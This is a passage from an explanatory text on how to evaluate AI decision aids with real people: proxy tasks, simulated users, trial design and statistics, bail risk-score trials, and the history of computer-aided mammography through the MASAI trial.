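A proxy task is an easier task that stands in for the real one. In studies of explanations, researchers often ask people to predict what the AI will decide, on the theory that someone who can predict the AI's decisions understands the AI and will know when to follow it.

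Buçinca and colleagues tested this with the same plates of food and the same two kinds of explanation. One group of 183 people predicted the AI's answers, and another group of 102 made their own decisions, 65 of whom saw explanations.

| | Predicting the AI | Deciding with its help |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred explanation | examples (62%) | list (63%) |
| More trusted explanation | examples (58%) | list (65%) |
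| Score when the AI erred, examples | 40% | 63% |
| Score when the AI erred, list | 41% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the prediction task would have concluded that people like the examples and perform equally well with either the examples or the list. In the actual decision task, people preferred the list even though the examples helped them catch more of the AI's errors.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that attention explains the difference. People have to study the AI's explanation to predict what it will do, but they can make a decision while barely glancing at the explanation. A small follow-up supports this: when 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the examples, as in the prediction task. Asking nurses to think aloud is a standard way to find faults in a screen, but it may also make them more careful than they would be on a shift.

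The researchers repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. But the study compared only two explanations, so its general lesson is still less certain than its title suggests. A useless measure would pick the better of two designs half the time, so one wrong pick is weak evidence of how often preferences mislead. The two explanations also led to similar scores overall, and the 15-point gap is based on three wrong recommendations per person for each kind of explanation.

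A later experiment with clinicians had a different result. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, showed 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and asked them, under time pressure, whether each child needed a life-saving intervention. A simulated AI either summarised the patient's information or added a recommendation, which was occasionally wrong. The clinicians preferred the version with recommendations, and it was the only one that clearly beat having no AI. Their preference was consistent with these results, but the two AI versions did not differ significantly, so the study can't show that the clinicians preferred the better one. The overall preference also hides the fact that some clinicians disliked the recommendations.

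### Medical chatbots with and without people

A chatbot's exam score is also a proxy, and the Oxford study by Bean and colleagues shows how badly it can mislead. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant had the symptoms. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

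The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses in each group and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
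| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher.

The transcripts show where the models' knowledge was lost. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 91% to 99% when the models were given the full scenario. One reason is that people often left necessary information out of their first message, which happened in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. The rest of the loss came when people chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbot suggested 2.2 conditions on average, of which 34% were right, and 39% of the conditions in people's final answers were right, which is barely better than if they had picked from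 the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether easier tests would have predicted this. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

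The experiment ran in late 2024, so newer models may do better. A person with real symptoms might also describe them more fully than someone reading a scenario. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap. A more capable model could address the first loss by asking for the missing symptoms, but only a test with people can show whether they would then take its advice.

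### Programs in place of participants

Because testing with people is slow and expensive, many developers now have a second language model play the user. They often choose this model by how natural it sounds, but a model that sounds like a person may not make the same decisions as one. For *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), five internal experts rated six candidate models for realism, and the team chose Claude Sonnet 5.

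Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, beating the real participants by at least 26 points on conditions and 13 on actions. They were also far too uniform: in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores on actions only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard, and their scores on conditions didn't predict this at all. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give a developer no reason to trust the simulation.

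Other comparisons suggest why simulated users do too well. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an AI agent's success rate could vary by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a product tested only on simulated customers could fail these speakers without anyone noticing.

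#### Training a simulated user on real conversations

The simulated patients had only a written instruction to act like patients. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tried training a simulated user on real behaviour. They turned 396 exam questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning into tasks for people with a chatbot, and collected 7,336 conversations. As in the medical study, much information was lost when people put the questions to the chatbot. When people got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly alone, GPT-4o had given them the right answer in only 36% of the conversations.

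They then trained a simulated user on the conversations about 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and people's accuracy with the chatbot, question by question, where 1 would be perfect:

| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, must answer with one letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
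| Chatbot alone, answers freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than letting the chatbot answer freely without one. After training, it was the best method for both chatbots, but for Llama its advantage over the free answers was only 0.04, which could easily be chance with 124 questions. Its predictions for a question were still off by 15 to 17 points on average. The test also used the same subjects and the same two chatbots as the training data, so it doesn't show that the simulated user can predict results for a new chatbot or a new screen, which a developer needs.

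#### Can a program imitate reliance?

*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested whether language models rely on an AI's answers as often as people do. In an earlier experiment, 50 people had seen the beginning of an AI's answer and chosen whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The published results give the share who relied on the AI for five subjects and three levels of expressed certainty. When the AI sounded sure about college mathematics, 90% of people relied on it. One small language model did so 95% of the time and another 5%.

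The best simulated user missed the human rates by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of how much reliance changed from one subject to another were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no change would have been off by only 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with new people would be off by about 3.5 points. Another model ranked the 15 conditions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.87, but most of that ranking reflects people's unsurprising tendency to rely more on an AI that sounds sure.

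Wang and Hu had no records of individual participants and used open models of up to 72 billion parameters, which were not the strongest available. A stronger model might do better, but anyone who wants to use a model to measure reliance should first show that it beats the assumption of no effect.

### When to change the design

Suppose eight nurses try the mock-up of the alarm list, and three accept the low-risk label and never check the patient on extra oxygen. The hospital should change the design now. Waiting for the finished model would add little, because the nurses made real decisions and the AI's mistake follows from the data it will receive. The hospital should also now fix any problems that don't depend on the AI's accuracy, such as a hard-to-find button for moving a patient up the list.

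If none of the eight nurses accepts the label, the hospital has learned much less. Even if 31% of all nurses would accept it, there is about a 5% chance that none of eight would. A small test can therefore expose a common fault, but it can't show that a design is free of faults.

The hospital can adopt one of two mock-ups if it performs better across the plausible range of AI accuracy and the choice is easy to reverse. If the result depends on how the team scripted the errors, the team should wait to compare them until it has real output from the model.

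If nurses say they prefer one screen over another, that is a reason to ask them why, but not a reason to choose that screen. A strong dislike is worth taking seriously because staff may avoid the system. A prediction task is more useful when people fail it. If nurses can't predict what the AI will do even when they're concentrating on it, they probably won't manage on a busy shift, but success only shows that they can understand it when they try.

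Simulated users are best at suggesting where to look for problems. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025) found that a language model working through an app's screens could help predict the points where people saw a risk of failure, even though it did not behave like a person. Some faults can be fixed without further testing. For example, one chatbot in the Oxford study recommended that someone in the UK call Australia's emergency number, and a developer who saw that in a simulated conversation could fix it immediately. If the fault depends on how people would react, a few real users should try the design before anyone changes it. Even if the simulated users find nothing wrong, the test with people should go ahead as planned.

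## Designing a trial that can answer the question

Once the AI works, the hospital can run a full trial of the alarm list. It needs results from three conditions, or "arms", on comparable patients: nurses without the AI, the AI alone, and nurses with the AI. For the AI-only arm, the hospital just has to run the software on the trial's cases, but the two arms with nurses take more planning.

The arm without the AI should match what the hospital would otherwise do. Liu and colleagues call this the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term from Johnson and Zhang. Organisations without a predictive model usually have rules about who gets priority, rather than relying on unguided judgement. If the hospital's nurses already use NEWS2, they should have it in both arms. Otherwise, the AI's measured benefit will include what NEWS2 already provides through simple addition.

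### The same nurses or different ones

In a parallel trial, some nurses work with the AI and others work without it. Nurses differ in skill, so the trial needs many of them to average out these differences. In a crossover trial, every nurse works both ways, and the hospital compares her scores with and without the AI. If ρ is the correlation between nurses' scores in the two conditions, a crossover trial needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many nurses as a parallel trial to be equally precise. With a ρ of 0.6, 20 nurses can replace 100, though each of them does twice the work.

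In a crossover trial, the first half can affect the second. Nurses may remember patients, so trials that reuse cases leave a gap, called a washout period, between the halves. In Reverberi and colleagues' colonoscopy experiment, it was at least two weeks. Half the nurses should also start with the AI and half without it, so that practice and fatigue don't favour one condition.

A washout period helps nurses forget the patients they judged, but not what they learned from the AI. If the AI's warnings teach a nurse to take breathing rates more seriously, she will do better afterwards without the AI too, and the AI's benefit will look smaller than it is. The hospital can check for this by comparing the two groups using only the results from before they switch, which form a small parallel trial. It can also avoid repeating cases by having one group of nurses judge half the patients with the AI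 and the other half without it, while a second group does the reverse.

At least some of the nurses should work with no AI at all, even if the trial uses a person-first protocol, which records each nurse's answer before she sees the advice. A nurse who knows that advice is coming may put less effort into her first answer, so the first answers may not show how well nurses decide without AI.

### Nurses and patients are both samples

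The hospital wants to know how its nurses will do with future patients, so the patients in the trial are a sample, just as the nurses are. Researchers in medical imaging account for both kinds of sampling with a multi-reader multi-case design. Several doctors ("readers") interpret the same scans with and without the AI, and the analysis allows for the chance that other readers or other scans would have given a different result.

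For the alarm list, take the average gain in accuracy when nurses use the AI. Suppose the true gain varies between nurses with a standard deviation of 5 points and between patients with one of 20 points, and the remaining scatter in single decisions is 50 points. With R nurses who each judge the same C patients both ways, the standard error of the average gain is:

√(5²/R + 20²/C + 50²/RC)

| Nurses | Patients | Standard error |
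|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 3.0 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 200 | 2.4 points |
| 462 | 10 | 6.4 points |
| 40, in four groups | 400, with 100 for each group | 1.5 points |

With ten nurses and 100 patients, an observed gain of 5 points has a 95% interval of about −1 to 11, so it could be due to chance. An analyst who treated the 1,000 pairs of decisions as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.7 points and an interval of about 2 to 8, and would wrongly report a clear benefit.

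The fourth row has the same numbers of participants and patients as the Ohio State experiment. Its figures are invented, but they show why hundreds of participants can't make up for having only ten patients. The last row shows how to get a precise result with less work for each nurse. Each group of nurses gets its own patients, so the trial can cover 400 patients without any nurse judging more than 100.

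### When nothing goes wrong

Suppose nobody in the trial leaves an emergency unattended. If the true failure rate is p and the decisions are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 decisions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the trial's 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when a trial has no failures, the bound is 3 divided by the number of decisions.

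Decisions by the same nurse are rarely independent, because a nurse who overlooks one quiet patient is more likely to overlook another. If each nurse makes m decisions and the correlation between them is ρ, a common approximation for the effective sample is:

effective sample = number of decisions / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 30 nurses, 10 decisions each and a correlation of 0.1, that is 300/1.9, or about 158. The upper bound rises to about 1.9%.

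Giving the same nurses more patients helps little. If the 30 nurses make 100 decisions each, the trial has 3,000 decisions but an effective sample of only 275. However long the trial runs, 30 nurses with this correlation cannot provide an effective sample above 30/0.1 = 300. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need an effective sample of about 3,000, which would take 570 nurses making 10 decisions each. Even 570 nurses would be too few if they all judged the same few patients, because the formula does not account for the correlation between nurses who face the same case.

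The 300 decisions also have to be ones in which the failure could have happened. If the AI gave wrong advice in 60 of them, a nurse could have followed wrong advice in only those 60. The upper bound on how often nurses follow wrong advice is then nearly 5%, before any allowance for correlation. This is another reason to add cases on which the AI does badly and to score them separately.

### When the decision hides the answer

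The trial described so far uses patients whose outcomes are known. In live use, a decision can prevent anyone from learning what would have happened otherwise. For example, a US judge may require an arrested person to pay a deposit, called cash bail, before going free. If the person stays in jail, nobody finds out whether they would have committed a crime on release, so nobody can tell whether the bail was necessary. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It also arises when a nurse calls a doctor and the patient recovers, because nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered without the doctor.

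*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that avoided part of the problem. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail. Judges saw the assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases.

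An invented example shows how the method works:

| Per 1,000 people arrested | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no new crime | 600 | 615 |
| Released, new crime | 150 | 145 |
| Cash bail, unknown | 250 | 240 |

Because assignment was random, about the same number of people in each group, N, would commit no new crime if released. Without the score, the judge released 600 of them and needlessly set bail for the other N − 600. With the score, the judge released 615 and needlessly set bail for N − 615. The score therefore prevented 15 needless bail decisions, even though nobody knows N. It also prevented 5 releases that led to a crime, for a total of 20 fewer errors.

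In general, where ℓ is how bad a needless bail decision is compared with a release that leads to a crime:

change in weighted errors = change in (released, crime) − ℓ × change in (released, no crime)

The method assumes that the score affects people only through the judge's decision, so judges must not tell defendants about it. It also assumes that a score shown in one case doesn't influence the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues kept only each person's first arrest, which excludes cases where a judge might remember that person's earlier score. But judges could still learn the score's general logic and apply it when the score isn't shown, which would hide some of the score's effect.

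#### Judge, score and pair

In the 1,891 cases analysed, judges agreed with the recommendation 70% of the time when they couldn't see it and 76% when they could. But seeing it did not significantly change their error rate for any of the three outcomes, overall or in any group defined by race or sex.

The trial had no arm in which the score decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst it could have done. Without seeing the score, judges released 195 people for whom it recommended bail. What those people did next is on record. Judges also required bail from 89 people whom the score would have released, and what those people would have done is unknown. Even if the score was right about all 89, the judges still made fewer errors overall as long as fewer than about 27% of the 195 went on to do what the score was meant to predict. (This is a simplified version of their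 calculation and ignores sampling error.)

Only 5% of the people in the study were arrested for a new violent crime, so the judges were clearly more accurate than the score on that outcome. For any new crime, the figure was 25% and the comparison was inconclusive. The paper's introduction says the score was also significantly less accurate than the judges about missed court dates. But the paper's later analysis favours the judges on that outcome only if a needless bail decision counts at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date, so the introduction seems to overstate the result.

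On all three outcomes, following the score would have led to more needless bail than the judges imposed, especially for non-white people. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judges. The results are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases, all from one county, so they are better evidence for the method than against risk scores in general.

#### What counts as a right decision

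The Wisconsin analysis counts bail as correct whenever the person would have offended if released without it, even if they would also have offended after paying bail and it therefore prevented nothing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, therefore considers what would happen under both decisions. It separates people who would not offend either way, people whom bail would stop from offending, people whom bail would cause to offend, and people who would offend either way.

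Nobody sees both outcomes for the same person, so this analysis needs the stronger assumption that the researchers know everything relevant that influenced the judge. This is more plausible than usual in their trial, which covered 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, because the judges decided from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files.

Utah's judges were harsher than the score, and Wisconsin's were more lenient. When Utah's judges saw the score, the share of people they released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%. Whether that was an improvement depends on how much weight is given to the harms of bail, crime and needless detention. The more weight bail is given, the wider the range of weights on the other two for which judges did better with the score. A hospital must likewise weigh a missed emergency against a needless call. Setting the weights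 before the trial prevents anyone from choosing them afterwards to suit the result.

### Could any answer count as right?

Many experiments conclude that people rely on AI too much or too little. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that most of them can't support such a conclusion, because the participants never had enough information to work out the best answer. They reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, of which 39 set tasks with a true answer that participants couldn't be sure of. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 7 gave participants enough information in every condition, and another 3 did so in some conditions.

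One paper uses an imaginary study to show why participants need to know how common the predicted event is. In the study, people decide whether to book a flight after an AI predicts whether it will be delayed. The researchers tell them that the AI is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are delayed. In a simplified version without confidence figures, suppose the AI is right about 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones. If half of all flights are delayed, a flight that the AI flags has an 80% chance of delay. If only a tenth are delayed, the chance is 31%. Whether booking a flagged flight is a mistake can therefore depend on the delay rate, which participants don't know.

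The scoring rule matters just as much. In one of their examples, a participant gains 50 cents for booking a punctual flight and loses a dollar for booking a delayed one. If she doesn't book, she loses 50 cents when the flight is punctual and gains 80 cents when it is delayed. Booking has the higher expected payoff only if the risk of delay is below about 36%. If all errors cost the same, that threshold rises to 50%, so booking at a 40% risk is wrong under the first rule but right under the second.

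According to Hullman and colleagues, a study that judges people's decisions has to specify:

- what could turn out to be true, such as "delayed" or "not delayed"
- which responses the participant can choose
- how each response scores under each outcome
- how common each outcome is and how the AI's output relates to it, unless the display already gives the probability of each outcome

The researchers should tell participants all of this, and use the same scoring rule to pay them and to analyse their answers. Researchers used the same rule for both in only 7 of the 39 studies. In 14, they paid a flat fee, so a careless answer earned as much as a careful one. Researchers also commonly quoted the AI's accuracy on one set of cases and then tested people on another, as in the bird-image experiment.

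Hullman and colleagues argue that a study which relies on nurses' own knowledge of how often patients deteriorate partly tests whether their experience happens to match the researchers' choice of cases. If a third of the trial's patients deteriorate but very few do on the ward, a nurse who sensibly expects few emergencies will appear to under-react. The researchers can tell her the trial's rate, although a sceptic could object that nobody gives nurses such figures on the ward. Alternatively, they can record her own answer first and study how she chooses between it and the AI's.

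Some conclusions from the other studies can still be valid despite this criticism. If participants were randomly assigned and did better with the AI, the AI helped them under those conditions, whatever they knew. But the researchers can't conclude that the participants were biased. The omission is less serious for a hospital that only wants to know whether the alarm list helps than for one that wants to know why it doesn't.

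Participants can get the missing information from practice cases with answers or from feedback during the trial. With feedback, they improve as they go, so the analyst should report early and late cases separately.

### Measures beyond accuracy

In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing for US defence testers, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) warn that a mission's outcome alone can't show where a team is vulnerable. They describe a drone that finds disaster survivors, a robot that carries them out and a medic who treats them. Everyone might survive the test even though the medic was nearly overwhelmed, and a slightly larger disaster would then go badly. Their measures therefore also cover how the team works, including workload, attention, timeliness and reliance.

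The briefing lists dozens of measures, and a hospital that compared them all would find some differences by chance. The hospital should choose one main measure in advance, such as errors weighted by severity, and treat results on the rest as tentative. Decision time is probably the most important secondary measure. If nurses in the trial can take as long as they like, they may check the AI's advice far more carefully than they could on a shift. A realistic time limit prevents this, and the software can record how long each decision takes.

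Detecting whether an AI's effect differs between groups of patients takes a larger sample than most trials have. If half the patients are men and half are women, the standard error of the difference between the AI's effects on the two groups is about twice that of its overall effect, so detecting a difference as large as the overall effect would take four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect itself. In the Wisconsin study, women made up 21% of cases, so the estimates for them were roughly half as precise as the overall ones. When a trial is too small to detect such differences reliably, finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the AI affects the groups equally.

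The trial should also record how sure nurses are of their judgments. Suppose that without the AI, nurses judge 80% of patients correctly and are 80% sure on average. With the AI, they judge 85% correctly but are 95% sure, which makes them overconfident by 10 points. On a ward where nurses can call for help because they are worried, this overconfidence could lead to fewer calls about the patients they misjudge.

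To get honest answers, the researchers need a scoring rule that rewards honesty. One such rule penalises the squared gap between a nurse's stated probability of being right and the outcome, which counts as 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong. A nurse who is 70% sure and says so expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she instead claims to be certain, she expects a penalty of 0.3.

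### Why not just ask people whether the AI helped?

People can be wrong even about whether an AI saves them time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from software projects they knew well, 246 in total, and randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI tools. This let them compare each programmer's work under both conditions, as in a crossover trial, without anyone doing the same task twice.

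Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before the trial, the programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Surveying them instead of timing their work would therefore have suggested a large benefit. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since the 95% interval ran from about 2% to 39%. The result applies to early-2025 tools used by people who already knew their code very well.

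METR's follow-up, reported in February 2026, estimated a speedup instead. Programmers from the original trial were an estimated 18% faster with newer tools, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. Newly recruited programmers were an estimated 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, so neither result rules out the possibility that the tools had no effect.

METR also doubted the new estimates because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without it. If those were the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimated its benefit. Random assignment can't correct for this, because it balances only the tasks that people submit. A hospital could have the same problem once its nurses depend on the alarm list, which is a good reason to run the trial before then.

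## Whether test results carry over to real use

Even a well-run trial shows only how certain nurses did with certain patients under the trial's conditions. The hospital wants to know how its whole staff will do with the alarm list for years. Researchers call this question external validity, and it depends on how closely the test matches real use. For the invented hospital, the differences might look like this:

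| | In the trial | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| People | nurses who volunteered | everyone on the rota, including temporary staff |
| Cases | a third of patients deteriorate | very few do |
| AI errors | wrong about one patient in four | wrong about one patient in 200 |
| Time pressure | one case at a time, with a time limit | overlapping alarms and interruptions |
| Stakes | no patient can come to harm | a patient could die |
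| Workflow | complete data and a working screen | late entries, slow computers, no doctor free |

Weighting the results for each kind of case by how common it is in real use can correct for some of these differences. But if rarity, fatigue or fear of blame changes what a nurse does, weighting the trial's results will not show it.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

The best-documented case of test results failing to carry over to real use comes from breast screening. In June 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) system that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. According to the FDA's record (1998), the system shows its marks after the radiologist has finished an initial reading, so the approved protocol was person-first. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*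 reported that radiologists in studies found about 80 of every 100 cancers without the device and almost 88 with it.

#### What the early studies measured

Some of the most encouraging evidence came from old mammograms. *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Burhenne, 2000) examined 427 earlier mammograms of women whose cancers were later found by screening. Panels of radiologists decided that 115 of these mammograms should have led to calling the woman back for more tests. The computer-aided detection software had correctly marked 89 of the 115.

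By this count, the original radiologists had found 427 of 542 cancers, or 79%. If they had acted on every correct CAD mark, they would have found 516, or 95%. But the study did not test whether radiologists would act on the marks, and it concluded only that CAD "could have potentially" reduced the misses. It did check for extra false alarms in practice, and found that 14 radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before CAD was installed and 7.6% afterwards.

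*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, published in 2003, tested people and software together. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of which contained a cancer that screening had missed. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%.

This trade-off looks better in the test than it would in real screening, where about 5 in 1,000 women have cancer, compared with a quarter of the test's cases. In the test, the radiologists made about two extra recalls for each extra cancer they found. With the same changes in rates, 1,000 women at a real screening would have about 69 extra recalls and 0.5 extra cancers found, or roughly 140 recalls per cancer. This estimate is rough because the test used only cancers that were hard to see.

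The manufacturer's claims also shrank. According to a copy of an FDA record on the site beudamed, the product's labelling once said CAD could lead to early detection of 30,500 more cancers for every 100,000 that screening detects. In February 2002, the FDA approved new wording that claimed earlier detection of up to 23.4% of cancers, and only in women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before.

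Payment seems to have affected the use of computer-aided detection (CAD) more than any of this. US radiologists used CAD for under 5% of screening mammograms in 2001, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

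#### What happened in clinics

In 2007, Fenton and colleagues reported on 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven facilities adopted ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002. Lehman and colleagues later studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. The table shows sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist flagged, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologist cleared.

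| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, with CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's data, specificity clearly fell and biopsies rose by a fifth, while the gain in sensitivity could have been due to chance. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found. The recall figure is close to the 140 calculated above, though partly by luck. Only 156 women developed cancer after a CAD-assisted mammogram, and a study would have needed about 750,000 mammograms to settle whether sensitivity had improved.

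Supporters of CAD had several replies. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study* describes radiologist Matthew Gromet's review of 231,221 mammograms, which found better sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. It also quotes a breast-imaging consultant who said that newer software made fewer false marks and that Fenton's later study, from 2011, had used film instead of digital images. One could also object that radiologists had not had time to learn to use CAD.

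Lehman and colleagues answered most of these points. All their mammograms were digital, and leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. This suggests CAD caused some radiologists to miss cancers, but Lehman and colleagues urge caution because it is a subgroup result. The study was also observational, so radiologists might have used CAD more for difficult mammograms.

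The extra false alarms had disappeared by the time of the second study. The software may have improved, or radiologists may have learned to dismiss its marks. If they dismissed nearly all of them, that would explain why CAD no longer did much visible harm but still didn't help.

#### Why the benefit disappeared

One explanation is the number of false marks. Radiology Today describes a typical screening programme in which four of every 1,000 women have cancer and a radiologist may miss one of those four cancers. If the software makes two false marks per mammogram, the radiologist would have to dismiss about 2,000 of them to benefit from the one mark on the missed cancer. In the 2003 reader test, where screening had missed all the cancers, the software made about 21 marks for each cancer it marked. Radiologists in that test therefore had far more reason to take a mark seriously than they would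 in a clinic.

Radiologists can also rely too much on the absence of a CAD mark. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study in which radiologists were less likely to flag a visible lesion without calcium deposits if CAD had not marked it. Radiology Business reports that Ajay Kohli and Saurabh Jha, two doctors who reviewed why CAD failed, also blamed missed lesions of this type and worried that the software could give novices a false sense of security. Burhenne's study could not have detected this over-reliance because it counted only what radiologists might gain from correct marks.

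CAD may also have helped find less dangerous cancers. In Lehman's data, radiologists found no more invasive cancers with CAD than without it, but they did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts (1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms instead of 0.9). This form often grows slowly, so finding more of it may save few lives.

Nobody knows how closely radiologists kept to the approved protocol. Fenton and colleagues recorded whether a facility used CAD, but not how radiologists used it on each mammogram. A busy radiologist could have looked at CAD's marks before finishing her own reading, which would have departed from the protocol that the FDA approved.

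By the time Medicare stopped paying for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 2018, CAD was adding more than $400 million a year in unnecessary costs, according to two doctors, Elmore and Lee (Medical Xpress, 2022). They also warn about newer AI, and want Medicare to tie payment for it to better outcomes for patients, not just better technical performance.

### A trial inside a screening programme

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a newer AI under much more realistic conditions. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national screening programme to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The ASCO Post reports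 that the AI also highlighted suspicious areas.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers. The trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. A high rate suggests that screening is missing too many cancers. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so AI-supported screening met the trial's standard for "non-inferior", meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

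The 12% reduction reported in some headlines corresponds to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The stronger results are that radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers. Epocrates reports that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

Those percentages imply that screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within those two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done any harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to show how many.

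MASAI differed from the American experience in nearly every respect:

| | CAD in the US | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| System | software that marked features associated with cancer | AI trained and tested on over 200,000 scans |
| Usual practice | often one radiologist | two radiologists |
| Protocol | the radiologist reads, then checks the marks | the AI's score decides whether one or two radiologists read |
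| Test | selected films before approval, observational studies afterwards | randomised trial on women attending screening |

With so many differences, we can't tell how much of MASAI's success came from the better AI. Most of the reduction in work probably came from the protocol. If work is measured only by the number of readings, a 44% reduction means that about 12% of women still had a double reading.

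The final column also lists the conditions that another country would have to match. ecancer reports that the researchers think their findings could justify using AI in screening programmes, particularly where staff are short. That seems reasonable for programmes that already use double reading. But a clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram has no second reading to eliminate, and MASAI did not compare one radiologist using AI with one radiologist working alone.

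### The eye clinics in Thailand

Google had a system that detected diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can cause blindness, from photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess. This allowed a fair comparison between the algorithm and human graders, but it left out the unclear images that clinics regularly deal with.

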